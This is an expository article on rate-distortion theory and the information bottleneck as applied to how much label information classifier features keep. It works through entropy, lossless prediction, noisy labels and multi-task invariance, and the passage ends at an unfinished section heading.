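# Rate-distortion theory and source coding as an account of what classifier features keep about labels

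## Entropy, codes and rate-distortion: the background

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression, gives the smallest number of bits that can describe data when the description may be wrong up to a set limit. Claude Shannon laid its foundations in 1948 and 1959, with telegraphs, telephones and television in mind. Machine-learning researchers have since applied it to neural networks, especially classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes.

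An image classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, with three eight-bit colour values per pixel, takes up 24,576 bits. The network computes a list of numbers from the photograph, called the features, and chooses the class from those numbers alone. The features surely need to carry far fewer than 24,576 bits for the network to name the class as well as anyone could from the photograph itself. *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction* (Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues, 2021) puts a typical image for classification at about 1 megabyte and a detailed caption, which is usually enough to classify it, at about 1 kilobyte. If the photograph leaves no doubt about its class, the features need at most about 3.3 bits to identify one of ten classes. Experiments can test whether trained networks come near that figure,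 but only once "carry" has an exact definition.

Throughout, X is the input, Z is the features (or representation), Y is the label (the correct class), and K is the number of classes.

### Entropy and mutual information

An event of probability p brings a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits: one bit for heads on a fair coin, ten bits for something that happens once in 1,024 trials. Entropy, which Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced as a measure of information, is the average surprise. For a label with probabilities p(y),

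H(Y) = Σ p(y) log₂(1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one label is certain, and it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all K labels are equally likely. With only two outcomes, of probability p and 1 − p, it reduces to the binary entropy function h(p), which climbs from 0 at p = 0 to one bit at p = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at p = 1.

Shannon required a measure of uncertainty to vary continuously with the probabilities, to grow with the number of equally likely outcomes, and to stay the same when one choice is split into two successive choices. For example, a choice among outcomes of probability 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 must have the same uncertainty as a fair coin flip followed, half the time, by a second choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Both come to 1.46 bits. Up to the choice of unit, only the formula above meets all three requirements. Shannon put little weight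 on this derivation, though, and justified the definition by its consequences.

Knowing one quantity usually reduces uncertainty about another. The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows Z. Suppose the ten classes are equally likely, six of them animals and four of them vehicles, and suppose a crude network keeps a single feature, "animal" or "vehicle". After "animal" there are six candidates left, which makes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty; after "vehicle" there are four, which makes 2 bits. Weighting these by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 2.35 bits, against 3.32 at the outset. The reduction, 0.97 bits, is the mutual information between label and feature:

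I(Y;Z) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Mutual information is symmetric, never negative, and zero only when the two variables are independent. The mutual information between input and features, I(X;Z), is called the rate. It is the average number of bits the features carry about an input. If a network always computes the same features from the same input, knowing X leaves no uncertainty about Z, so the rate equals the entropy of the features, H(Z).

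Accuracy is a poor measure of information. In an example of Shannon's, a line carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and noise flips one in a hundred. The receiver gets 990 correct digits a second but only 919 bits of information, because not knowing which digits are wrong reduces the information by h(0.01) ≈ 0.081 bits per digit. If the noise grows until the output is unrelated to the message, half the digits will still be correct by chance, but the line will transmit no information.

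A classifier's features come from the input alone. When a new photograph arrives, the network has no access to its label, so the three quantities form a chain, Y → X → Z: the class shapes the photograph and the photograph fixes the features. For anyone who already has X, then, Z adds nothing about Y. Two inequalities follow:

I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X) and I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

The inequality I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X) follows from writing the information that X and Z jointly hold about Y in two ways. It equals I(Y;X) plus whatever Z adds to X, which is zero. It also equals I(Y;Z) plus whatever X adds to Z, which cannot be negative. The same argument from the other end of the chain gives I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z). The two inequalities together make up the data-processing inequality. In the form Shannon had in 1948, the recovered message cannot hold more information about the original than the received signal holds about the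 transmitted one, whatever the encoding and decoding. Computation on a photograph therefore cannot create information about its class, but it can make that information easier to use, which is the purpose of a network.

The inequality I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) sets a lower bound on the rate, so features with three bits about the label need a rate of at least three bits. Features cannot always reach this bound. For example, let X be a fair coin flip and let Y be a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. X holds only 0.53 bits about Y, but features that keep all 0.53 bits must distinguish heads from tails, which takes a full bit. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026), which treats the training of large language models as lossy compression, uses the line I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z) as its bound on compression and notes that the true frontier can require a higher rate.

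### Source coding

Source coding means describing data in as few bits as possible. Shannon's source coding theorem shows that exact recovery of a source with entropy H bits per symbol requires an average of at least H bits per symbol, and that codes for long sequences can come arbitrarily close to H. Shannon originally stated the result in terms of transmission. A noiseless channel with a capacity of C bits per second can carry the source's symbols at any average rate below C/H symbols per second, but never above C/H.

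A long run of n independent symbols from a source with entropy H almost surely contains each symbol in about its expected proportion. There are only about 2^(nH) of these typical sequences, so about nH bits are enough to identify one. The other sequences can have long codewords without adding much to the average length, because they rarely occur. Shannon's example uses four letters, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and hence an entropy of 7/4 bits. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 use one digit for the most common letter and three for the two rarest, and they average exactly 7/4 digits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader can split a string of them without separators.

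Ten equally likely labels have an entropy of log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, but a single label must be coded in a whole number of binary digits. If all codewords have the same length, each needs four digits, and six of the sixteen combinations go unused. Giving six labels three-digit codewords and the other four labels four-digit codewords lowers the average to 3.4 digits. Coding three labels at a time lowers it to 3.33 digits per label, because the 1,000 possible triples fit into the 1,024 codewords of ten digits. Well-chosen longer blocks can bring the average as close to the entropy as desired.

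The label's entropy is 3.32 bits only if the ten classes are equally common. If one class made up 91% of the data and the other nine 1% each, the entropy would be 0.72 bits.

### Distortion and the rate-distortion function

Exact recovery is sometimes impossible and often unnecessary. A continuous quantity such as sound pressure takes infinitely many bits to record exactly, and engineers want it only to within some tolerance. Shannon's 1948 paper therefore closes by defining the rate of a source relative to a required fidelity. Shannon (1959), in *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion*, developed this idea for sources with a finite alphabet. In *Rate Distortion Theory*, a chapter of their information theory textbook, Cover and Thomas (1991) credit the 1959 paper with the first rate-distortion theorem.

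The theory needs a distortion measure, a number d(y, ŷ) for the cost of reproducing y as ŷ. Under Hamming distortion the cost is 0 for a correct symbol and 1 for a wrong one, so the average distortion is the error rate. The rate-distortion function is then

R(D) = the minimum of I(Y;Ŷ) over all ways of producing Ŷ from Y with average distortion at most D.

The rate-distortion function R(D) is the minimum of the mutual information I(Y;Ŷ) subject to a limit D on distortion. Krishnamachari (2026), in *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion*, explains that I(Y;Ŷ) measures how much information the encoder must transmit, because anything the reproduction reveals about the source must have passed through the encoder. The distortion limit separately guarantees that the reproduction is good enough. By the rate-distortion theorem, codes that meet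 this limit exist at every rate above R(D), and none exist below it.

Allowing errors saves bits because one codeword can then represent many sequences. Krishnamachari's smallest example encodes two fair binary digits with one bit. The encoder keeps only the first digit, and the decoder repeats it in place of the second. The second digit is wrong half the time, so a quarter of all digits are wrong, at a rate of half a bit per digit. No code for blocks of two does better at this rate. But R(0.25) for a fair binary source is only 1 − h(0.25) ≈ 0.189 bits per digit. Longer blocks can approach this limit, and their excess rate over R(D) shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the block length.

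With K equally likely labels the count goes as follows. There are Kⁿ sequences of n labels. A codeword can stand for every sequence that differs from it in about a fraction D of the positions. There are about 2^(n·h(D)) ways to choose which positions are wrong, and (K − 1)^(nD) ways to fill them with wrong labels. Dividing Kⁿ by the product of these two numbers gives the number of codewords, and taking the logarithm per label gives

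R(D) = log₂ K − h(D) − D log₂(K − 1),

valid up to D = 1 − 1/K, the error rate of blind guessing, where the rate reaches zero. Cover and Thomas leave this case as an exercise and supply the tools for a proper proof. The uncertainty that remains about a label after seeing a reproduction with error rate D is at most h(D) + D log₂(K − 1), so the information cannot be less than log₂ K minus that amount. A reproduction that is right with probability 1 − D, and otherwise picks one of the K − 1 wrong labels at random, meets the bound exactly.

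For ten classes and an error rate of 5%, the subtraction 3.32 − 0.29 − 0.16 leaves about 2.88 bits. The table compares the optimum with a naive scheme in which the sender and receiver agree to skip some labels and the receiver guesses them.

| Error rate | Fewest bits per label, R(D) | Bits per label if skipped labels are guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| 1% | 3.21 | 3.29 |
| 5% | 2.88 | 3.14 |
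| 10% | 2.54 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0.74 | 1.48 |
| 90% | 0 | 0 |

The optimal code needs fewer bits than the naive scheme because its errors can fall on any label. The naive scheme reveals to the receiver which labels are guesses, and that information takes extra bits. The rate also falls fastest when the first errors are allowed, so the last few per cent of accuracy require the most bits per percentage point.

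The formula bears on classifiers through the data-processing inequality. The classifier's guess Ŷ comes from the features, which come from the input, so

I(X;Z) ≥ I(Y;Z) ≥ I(Y;Ŷ) ≥ R(D).

Any network with a 5% error rate on ten balanced classes must therefore have features with a rate of at least 2.88 bits, whatever its architecture. This bound on mutual information holds even though a network handles photographs one at a time, because the random rule in the proof works on one label at a time and its information is exactly R(D). Long blocks are needed for storage, since a single label cannot be written in 2.88 binary digits.

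### Log loss and Bayes risk

An error rate scores each answer as right or wrong, but classifiers output a probability for every class, and the usual score for those probabilities is log loss. If the classifier gives probability q(y) to the correct label y, the loss is −log₂ q(y) bits. The loss is 1 bit when that probability is 1/2. It is 3.32 bits when the classifier spreads probability evenly over ten classes, whichever class is correct, and almost 10 bits when a confident mistake leaves the correct class a probability of 1/1000.

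One of Shannon's proofs of the source coding theorem uses a code that gives a message of probability p a codeword between log₂(1/p) and log₂(1/p) + 1 binary digits long. Someone who has the features of many photographs could use the classifier's probabilities to build such a code for the true labels. The average log loss in bits is the number of digits this code needs per label, apart from a rounding overhead that long blocks spread over many labels. Machine-learning software mostly uses natural logarithms and reports the loss in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so an untrained ten-class classifier starts near 2.30 nats, or 3.32 bits.

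The Bayes risk is the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach from the available information. Under log loss the best predictor states the true probability of every class, and its average loss is the conditional entropy: H(Y|X) for a predictor that works from the input, H(Y|Z) for one that works from the features. Every other predictor pays a surplus on top. Moving from input to features therefore raises the best possible loss by

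H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(Y;X) − I(Y;Z),

which is exactly the information about the label that the features have dropped. When it is zero, Dubois and colleagues speak of lossless prediction.

Features that carry 2.88 bits about a balanced ten-way label leave 0.44 bits of uncertainty, so no classifier that reads only those features can have an average log loss below 0.44 bits. A higher log loss does not imply that the features leave more uncertainty, because log loss also depends on the probabilities the classifier assigns. For example, a classifier that always gives the correct class a probability of 0.6 has a log loss of 0.74 bits but makes no errors, so its features must determine the label.

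Dubois and colleagues use this increase in Bayes risk as a distortion in Shannon's sense, for a whole set of tasks at once. This works because rate-distortion theory does not require the compressed object to look like the original. In image compression, the decoder must rebuild the picture, and distortion compares pixels. For a classifier, Z can be any list of numbers, the rate is I(X;Z), and the distortion is the increase in predictive loss from using Z in place of X. It then makes sense to ask how few bits a classifier's features could need, since they only have to keep the details of the image that bear on the label.

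### Source coding and channel coding

Source coding, such as the four-letter code above, removes redundancy from a message. Channel coding, the subject of the other half of Shannon's 1948 paper, adds redundancy so that the message survives noise. For channel coding, Shannon borrows a method from Richard Hamming for a line on which noise flips at most one digit in every block of seven. Positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the four message digits. Positions 4, 2 and 1 hold check digits, which the sender chooses so that three sums are even: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7; positions 2, 3, 6 and 7; and positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.

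To send the message 1011, the transmitter emits 0110011. If noise flips the fifth digit, 0110111 arrives. The receiver recomputes the three sums in that order and finds them odd, even and odd. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 101, which is five in binary, so the receiver flips the fifth digit back. The seven digits carry four bits of message, the most that can be sent reliably over this channel, because each block has eight equally likely outcomes (no error, or an error in one of seven places) and identifying the outcome takes log₂ 8 = 3 of the seven bits.

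Real systems trade compression off against protection from errors. Shannon observed that compressing English properly could save about half the transmission time on a noiseless telegraph. Operators left the redundancy in, which let readers correct garbled letters from context.

Source coding and channel coding both apply to classifier features and are easy to confuse there. If a network sends every photograph of a class to the same point, ten balanced classes yield ten points. The rate is log₂ 10 bits wherever those points lie, so wide, even spacing is no evidence about the rate. The distance between the points determines how much disturbance the features can take before the classifier mistakes one class for another, which is a question of channel coding. Late in training, classifiers tend towards this one-point-per-class arrangement, with the points spaced symmetrically, a tendency researchers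 call neural collapse.

### The parts of a classifier

A standard classifier consists of an encoder and a linear classifier. The encoder is a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) writes the encoder as a composition of functions and calls its output the features. Here Z means the output of the last layer before the class decision, a vector of perhaps 512 numbers.

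The linear classifier on top holds one weight vector w_k and one offset b_k for each class. It gives class k the score s_k = w_k · z + b_k, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

q(k|z) = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j).

A linear classifier draws a flat boundary between any two classes. It cannot separate classes that wind around each other, so the encoder must arrange the features to let flat boundaries separate them. Two sets of features can hold the same information about the label, but one is "easier to use" if a linear classifier can extract more of that information from it, and the difference can be large.

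Training runs labelled examples through both parts, computes the average log loss (also called cross-entropy loss), and changes all the weights in small steps that lower it. On new data from the same source, this average cannot fall below H(Y|Z), and any excess over H(Y|Z) comes from errors in the linear classifier's probabilities. On the training examples, the average can be lower than H(Y|Z) because a large network can memorise their labels.

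The loss has no rate term, so it trains the encoder to keep information about the label without penalizing it for also keeping information about the background, the lighting or the breed of the dog. The features have plenty of room for these details, since 512 numbers at 32 bits each occupy 16,384 bits, nearly five thousand times log₂ 10.

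## Theorems for one label: when a compact representation predicts without loss

For a single known label, a few lines of algebra give the minimum number of bits features need to predict it as well as the full input does. This minimum depends on whether the input fully determines the label.

### The condition for lossless prediction

A predictor that reads the input pays a penalty on top of the Bayes risk H(Y|X) whenever it departs from the true class probabilities p(y|x). Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, show that this penalty is the average over inputs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence

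D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)),

where p holds the true class probabilities and q the stated ones. The divergence is the number of extra bits per label that come from using q when the truth is p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q agree.

The best predictor that reads only the features states p(y|z), a weighted average of p(y|x) over the inputs that share the feature value z. Its penalty is the average of D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)). This penalty is the rise in Bayes risk, I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y). Because Z adds nothing about Y to what X holds, it also equals I(X;Y|Z):

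H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = I(X;Y) − I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is a conditional mutual information, the information the input still gives about the label once the features are known. Prediction is lossless exactly when this term is zero, in which case statisticians call Z sufficient for Y. This condition means that two photographs can share a feature value only if their class probabilities are the same.

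The class probabilities themselves are therefore the most economical sufficient features. Tegmark and Wu (2019), in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks*, prove that the list W of probabilities P(Y=k|X), with one class left out because the total is 1, keeps all the information the input has about the label. For a choice between cat and dog, W is one number between 0 and 1. No sufficient features can be coarser than W, because p(y|z) = p(y|x) means that anyone who has Z can work out W. By the data-processing inequality, the lowest lossless rate is

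min I(X;Z) = H(W),

the entropy of the class probabilities. This is not the entropy of the label, although the two coincide in one important case.

### Label information and superfluous information

The rate of any features splits into a part about the label and a remainder. The information that X and Y jointly hold about Z is I(X;Z), since Y adds nothing once X is known. It is also I(Z;Y) plus whatever X adds to Y. Therefore

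I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The term I(X;Z|Y) is the superfluous information, which is what the features reveal about the input to someone who already knows its label. Suppose the features record a photograph's class, one of ten, and its background, one of four, with all forty combinations equally likely. The rate is 5.32 bits, of which 3.32 concern the label and 2 are superfluous. Information is superfluous only relative to a label, because a dog's breed is superfluous for recognising dogs but not for a later task of naming breeds.

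Now suppose that the input determines the label, Y = f(X), so that every photograph has one correct class. Then I(X;Y) = H(Y), and lossless features must have I(Z;Y) = H(Y). Their rate is H(Y) plus the superfluous information, so the minimum lossless rate is H(Y), about 3.32 bits for ten balanced classes and 9.97 for a thousand. The class number reaches this minimum, as does any one-to-one relabelling of the classes. If the network computes its features without randomness, they reach the minimum only when each class has a single point of its own. This compression is impossible when the target differs for every input. Pereg (2026), in *Information Theoretic Perspective on Representation Learning*, makes this point about regression tasks in which the output is a one-to-one function of the input, where features collapsed to one point per class fail.

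When Y = f(X), each bit of additional log loss allowed lowers the minimum rate by one bit. If the log loss may rise by d bits, then I(X;Z) ≥ I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z) ≥ H(Y) − d. A scheme that copies the label into Z with probability α = 1 − d/H(Y), and otherwise records a blank, meets this bound. Its rate is αH(Y) = H(Y) − d. Its loss is H(Y) when Z is blank and zero otherwise, so the average loss is (1 − α)H(Y) = d.

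### The information bottleneck

Rate-distortion theory requires a choice of distortion measure, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, regarded as its main problem. A transcript of speech has far lower entropy than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but nobody knows which distortion measure on sound waves would pick out the words. Tishby et al. proposed defining relevant information as information about a second variable, such as the transcript for recognising words or the speaker's identity for recognising voices. The information bottleneck problem is to find features Z of an input X with the lowest rate I(X;Z) among those that keep a given amount of information I(Z;Y) about the second variable Y.

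Most researchers replace the limit with a weight β and maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z),

so that a larger β puts a higher price on each bit of rate. (Tishby and colleagues put the weight on the other term, so their β is the reciprocal of this one.) In the solution, input x receives the feature value z with probability proportional to p(z) · 2^(−D/β), where D is the divergence D(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)). This has the same form as the solution of an ordinary rate-distortion problem, with D as the distortion. Tishby and colleagues had not assumed the divergence; it emerged from the optimisation. Its average is exactly the excess log loss derived above.

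The original argument for using mutual information was largely intuitive. An operational meaning came later, from a coding problem that Zaidi and colleagues set out in their tutorial. A sender sees only X, a noisy view of a hidden source Y, and describes a block of n inputs with nR binary digits. The receiver wants Y, and answers with a probability for each label, scored by log loss. Using long blocks, the sender and receiver can achieve a rate R and a loss D exactly when some Z made from X alone satisfies

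R ≥ I(X;Z) and D ≥ H(Y|Z).

Fixing D also fixes the information kept about Y, which is H(Y) − D, so the best trade-off between R and D is the same as the information bottleneck's. For a classifier, the class is the hidden source and the photograph is the noisy view of it.

When X is a fair coin flip and the label Y is a copy of X that is wrong one time in ten, features that predict Y as well as X does need the full bit of rate and still leave 0.469 bits of log loss. At lower rates, the best features are a copy of X that is wrong with some probability q. Their rate is 1 − h(q), and they predict Y wrongly with probability 0.1 + 0.8q. At q = 0.01, the rate falls by 0.081 bits while the log loss rises by only 0.025 bits, a ratio of more than three to one. If X determined Y, the ratio would be exactly one to one. *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints*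 (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a closed formula for binary sources of this kind. The formula has no solution when the allowed log loss is below the entropy of the noise, because no features can predict the noise.

The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) presents the bottleneck as a response to most distributions lacking exact minimal sufficient statistics, meaning sufficient features that are as coarse as possible. With a finite set of classes, however, W is always such a statistic. The difficulty is instead that W can take a great many bits to store, or infinitely many, and the bottleneck offers a controlled way to keep fewer.

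### The curve for a label that the input determines

For each rate r, let F(r) be the most label information that any features of rate at most r can keep. Plotted against r, this is the information bottleneck curve. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, worked out its shape when Y = f(X). Label information can exceed neither the rate nor H(Y), and the copy-or-blank scheme reaches both limits, so

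F(r) = min(r, H(Y)).

The curve rises at 45 degrees to a corner where the rate and the label information both equal H(Y), then stays flat. This shape has three consequences that conflict with common uses of the bottleneck.

Varying β does not trace this curve. For any features and any β between 0 and 1,

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z) ≤ (1 − β) I(Z;Y) ≤ (1 − β) H(Y),

and an exact copy of the label attains the upper limit. Every β strictly between 0 and 1 therefore leads to the same place, the corner. At β = 1 all points on the slope tie, and at β = 0 all points on the flat part tie, as the follow-up paper *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (2019) restates in detail. Ordinary training on log loss corresponds to β = 0, so theory gives no reason for it to prefer the corner to any richer lossless features. On the other hand, anyone who wants the cheapest lossless features need not tune β with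 care, since in principle any value between 0 and 1 will find them. To reach points on the slope, Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest penalising the square of the rate, β I(X;Z)². On the slope this objective peaks at the single rate r = 1/(2β), so each β picks a different point.

Features can also be optimal and still uninteresting. Copy-or-blank features are optimal at every point of the slope, but they erase the whole label some of the time instead of merging similar classes. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they would not merge border collies with golden retrievers. Rate and log loss don't distinguish sensible merging from arbitrary merging, such as merging border collies with teapots. Sorting ten balanced classes into five pairs saves 1 bit of rate and adds 1 bit of log loss, whichever classes share a pair. Features with the same rate and log loss can have different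 error rates. The optimal ten-class code with a 5% error rate has a rate of 2.88 bits and a log loss of 0.44 bits. Copy-or-blank features at that rate have the same log loss, but a classifier that guesses when the label is blank is wrong 12% of the time.

If a deep network makes no errors on its data, its last layer determines the label, so H(Y|Z) = 0 there, and by the data-processing inequality every earlier layer must also hold all H(Y) bits. The layers can differ in rate but not in label information. For such a network, this rules out the trade-off Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby proposed in 2017, in which early layers give up compression to predict well and late layers give up prediction to compress well. With ten classes and 1% errors, Fano's inequality, the bound behind the formula for R(D), limits the missing label information to 0.11 bits, so no two layers can differ by more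 than that. The argument doesn't settle whether late layers compress, which has to be measured. It also requires each layer to depend only on the one before, so in a network with skip connections, the groups of units treated as layers must be chosen carefully.

Kolchinsky and colleagues believe that Y = f(X) holds for many if not most real classification problems. It holds almost automatically for a training set, even one with wrong labels, because each photograph usually appears once with one label. For a training set, the theorems therefore describe how the features relate to the recorded labels, and the classes of new photographs of the same kind may still be uncertain.

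### A demonstration on handwritten digits

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the theory in 2018 on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. Their network passed each image through a layer of only two units and added random noise to them, because the mutual information of continuous features can be infinite without noise. Training minimised log loss plus β times an estimate of I(X;Z). For each β, they trained the network 20 times and kept the best run.

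The usual objective gave only three kinds of solution across many values of β. At β = 0 the two units predicted the digit almost perfectly and carried about 11.5 bits about the image, although the digit itself contains only 3.32 bits. As soon as β was positive, the features shrank to ten tight clusters, one per digit, near the corner of the curve. Beyond β ≈ 0.45 they collapsed into one cluster that carried no information. In theory this collapse happens at β = 1, and the paper attributes the gap to practical details, such as an imperfect estimate of the rate and an optimiser that does not always find the best solution.

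The squared penalty did produce intermediate solutions. As β rose from 0.05 to 0.2, 0.5 and 2, the number of clusters fell from ten to six, three and one. At three clusters, one run put the digit 1 in one cluster, 7 in another and the other eight digits in the third, while other runs grouped the digits differently. The shapes of the digits don't explain these groupings. The copy-or-blank features could not appear here because the network could only compute a fixed position and add noise to it.

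The experiment used a small network on an easy dataset, with an estimated rather than exact rate. It supports the theory's account of the objective. Adding a small penalty on rate removed about eight superfluous bits that remained without it, and prediction on the training images stayed nearly perfect.

### Labels that are almost certain

The results survive a little noise in the labels. Let ε be the sum of the absolute differences between the true joint probabilities of inputs and labels and those of a world in which Y = f(X). If a fraction e of labels departs from f, then ε = 2e. Kolchinsky and colleagues define

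γ = 3ε log₂(1/ε) + 5ε log₂ K

and prove, for ε up to 1/2, that any features that maximise the usual objective have a rate between H(Y) − γ/(1 − β) and H(Y) + γ/β. Their label information is at least H(Y) − γ/(1 − β). The copy-or-blank features stay within γ of the best possible label information at every rate. Accurate layers can differ in label information only by an amount that shrinks to zero with ε.

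With ten balanced classes and one wrong label in a thousand, γ ≈ 0.09 bits, so at β = 1/2 the best features are guaranteed to lie within about 0.17 bits of the corner. With one wrong label in a hundred, γ ≈ 0.67 bits and the margin grows to 1.34 bits, compared with a label entropy of 3.32 bits. The bounds may be loose, but as they stand they guarantee little for datasets with more than a few mislabelled examples per thousand.

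### Four inputs with noisy labels

Suppose there are four equally likely inputs and a label that is 0 or 1. The probability that the label is 1 is 0.01 for input A, 0.1 for B, 0.9 for C and 0.99 for D. The two labels are equally common overall, so the label's entropy H(Y) is 1 bit. Knowing the input leaves an average of 0.275 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the input provides 0.725 bits of information about it.

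The four inputs all have different class probabilities, so sufficient features must distinguish all four. Predicting with no excess log loss therefore takes H(W) = 2 bits, twice the entropy of the label, and 1.275 of those bits are superfluous. The table compares these features with ones that use fewer bits.

| What the features distinguish | Rate (bits) | Lowest log loss (bits) | Lowest error rate |
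|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 0.275 | 5.5% |
| A, B, and C or D | 1.5 | 0.291 | 5.5% |
| A or B, from C or D | 1 | 0.307 | 5.5% |
| A or D, from B or C | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| nothing | 0 | 1 | 50% |

A one-bit feature that separates A and B from C and D is enough to minimize errors, because the best guess is 0 for A and B and 1 for C and D. It adds about 0.03 bits of log loss. Another one-bit feature, which separates the two near-certain inputs, A and D, from the less certain B and C, carries no information about the label.

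The lossless rate is sensitive to tiny differences in the label probabilities. If the four probabilities were 0.001, 0.002, 0.998 and 0.999, lossless prediction would still take 2 bits, yet merging A with B and C with D would add only about 0.0001 bits of log loss. The bounds for nearly certain labels are therefore compatible with the two-bit minimum. A little label noise can raise the rate needed for perfect prediction well above H(Y), while near-perfect prediction still takes about H(Y) bits. Noise can also push the lossless rate below H(Y), as when the label is independent of the input and zero bits are enough.

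Real photographs are closer to a continuum than to four cases. If the probability of "cat" varies continuously from one photograph to another, W takes infinitely many values and its entropy is infinite. Tegmark and Wu show that if W is reasonably smooth, sorting it into narrow enough bins keeps as much of the label information as desired. They then look for the way of dividing W into a few bins that keeps the most. In one experiment, they estimated W with a trained classifier and sorted photographs of cats and dogs into five groups by how cat-like they were. The result depends on the classifier, because its errors in estimating W lose label information before the sorting.

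### Losing information without losing accuracy

*Studying the Interplay between Information Loss and Operation Loss in Representations* (Silva, Tobar and colleagues, 2024) gives a general comparison of the information loss I(X;Y|Z) and the rise in the lowest achievable error rate when a classifier sees Z instead of X. Sufficient features never raise this error rate, but sufficiency is a stronger condition than accuracy requires. Let U be the best guess of the label from the full input. The weaker condition I(U;Y|Z) = 0, which means that U adds no information about the label once Z is known, is enough to guarantee the lowest error rate. The one-bit features that separate A and B from C and D satisfy this condition because they determine U, although their information loss is 0.03 bits.

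The theorem also covers a sequence of features whose weaker loss only tends to zero. In an example from Silva and colleagues, X follows a bell curve centred on K for one label and on −K for the other, where K is a fixed distance, and Z records whether X falls to the left of a narrow band around zero, inside it or to the right of it. As the band shrinks to zero width, the error rate approaches the optimum but the information loss does not vanish. When the best guess is unique for almost every input, they prove that the weaker condition holds in the limit exactly when the error rate reaches its optimum, so no weaker requirement would do. They acknowledge that the condition has a drawback, because U depends on the true probabilities, which are unknown when training a classifier.

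The extra bits in sufficient features are useful if the weights given to different errors may change. When p(y|z) = p(y|x), the features allow decisions about the label as good as those from the input, under any loss function. Suppose a missed 1 in the four-input example counts twenty times as much as a false alarm. The best policy is to answer 1 for B, C and D, which gives an average loss of 0.30 per input if a false alarm counts as 1. Features that merge A with B rule out this policy and raise the lowest average loss to 0.50, even though they still allow the lowest possible error rate.

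When the costs of errors are known and fixed, the bottleneck can favour features that keep more label information but lead to a higher average cost. Gao, Tang and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Compression for Minimizing Classification Error Probability*, minimise the rate under a limit on the cost of errors instead of on the log loss. In one of their examples, three labels have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and each of three possible inputs points mainly to a different label. Confusing the two rarer labels costs 1, but mistaking the common label for another costs only 0.0001. If the features can take only two values, the split that keeps the most label information, 0.76 bits, isolates the input that points to the common label. Its average cost is 0.25 and its rate is 0.99 bits. Isolating the input that points to one of the rarer labels keeps only 0.47 bits about the label, but it lowers the average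 cost to 0.05 and the rate to 0.85 bits.

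## Theorems for many tasks: the rate needed when future labels are unknown

The results so far apply to a single label known in advance. But people often reuse stored features, sometimes years later, to predict labels nobody had in mind at the start. Dubois and colleagues worked out how many bits features need to serve a whole set of prediction tasks, including tasks not yet specified.

### The worst task in a set

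Let T be a set of tasks. Each task is a label Y with its own probabilities p(y|x), such as whether a picture contains a dog or whether it is hand-drawn. Using the features in place of the input raises the Bayes risk of a task by H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X). As their distortion, Dubois and colleagues take the largest such rise in the set, the worst-case excess risk:

D_T(X,Z) = the maximum over tasks Y in T of H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X).

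When this is zero, prediction is lossless for every task in T. When it is at most d bits, no task loses more than d bits. An average over tasks would need a weight for each task, but nobody can assign weights to tasks that are still unknown.

If T contains every possible task, the lossless rate is H(X), the entropy of the input itself, as in Shannon's source coding theorem. This is because naming the exact photograph is also a task, and features that can do it must distinguish every photograph from every other. A lower rate requires an assumption about which differences between inputs won't matter for future tasks.

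### Maximal invariants

Dubois and colleagues express that assumption as an equivalence relation, which sorts the inputs into separate groups and treats the members of a group as interchangeable. A task is invariant if any two members of the same group have the same label probabilities p(y|x), though the label may still be noisy. Machine-learning practitioners make a similar assumption in data augmentation, when they crop, rescale or brighten a training photograph and keep its label.

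A maximal invariant is a function M that gives two inputs the same value exactly when they belong to the same group, so it identifies the group and keeps nothing else. If tasks are unaffected by rotation about the origin, a point's distance from the origin is a maximal invariant. If they are unaffected by changes of scale, the point's direction is one. For altered copies of photographs, the function that maps each copy to its unaltered original is one. Any two maximal invariants for the same groups are one-to-one relabellings of each other, so their entropies are equal and the choice between them does not matter.

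The groups must not overlap, which is a strong requirement. If turning any image by one degree never matters, then turning it by 180 degrees cannot matter either, since that is 180 one-degree turns in a row. But a half-turn changes a 6 into a 9, so reading digits is not an invariant task under this rule. The rule "small changes don't matter" defines proper groups only if each image is an altered copy of one identifiable original. Dubois and colleagues rely on this when they take the original image as M(X).

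### Why predicting M(X) is the hardest task

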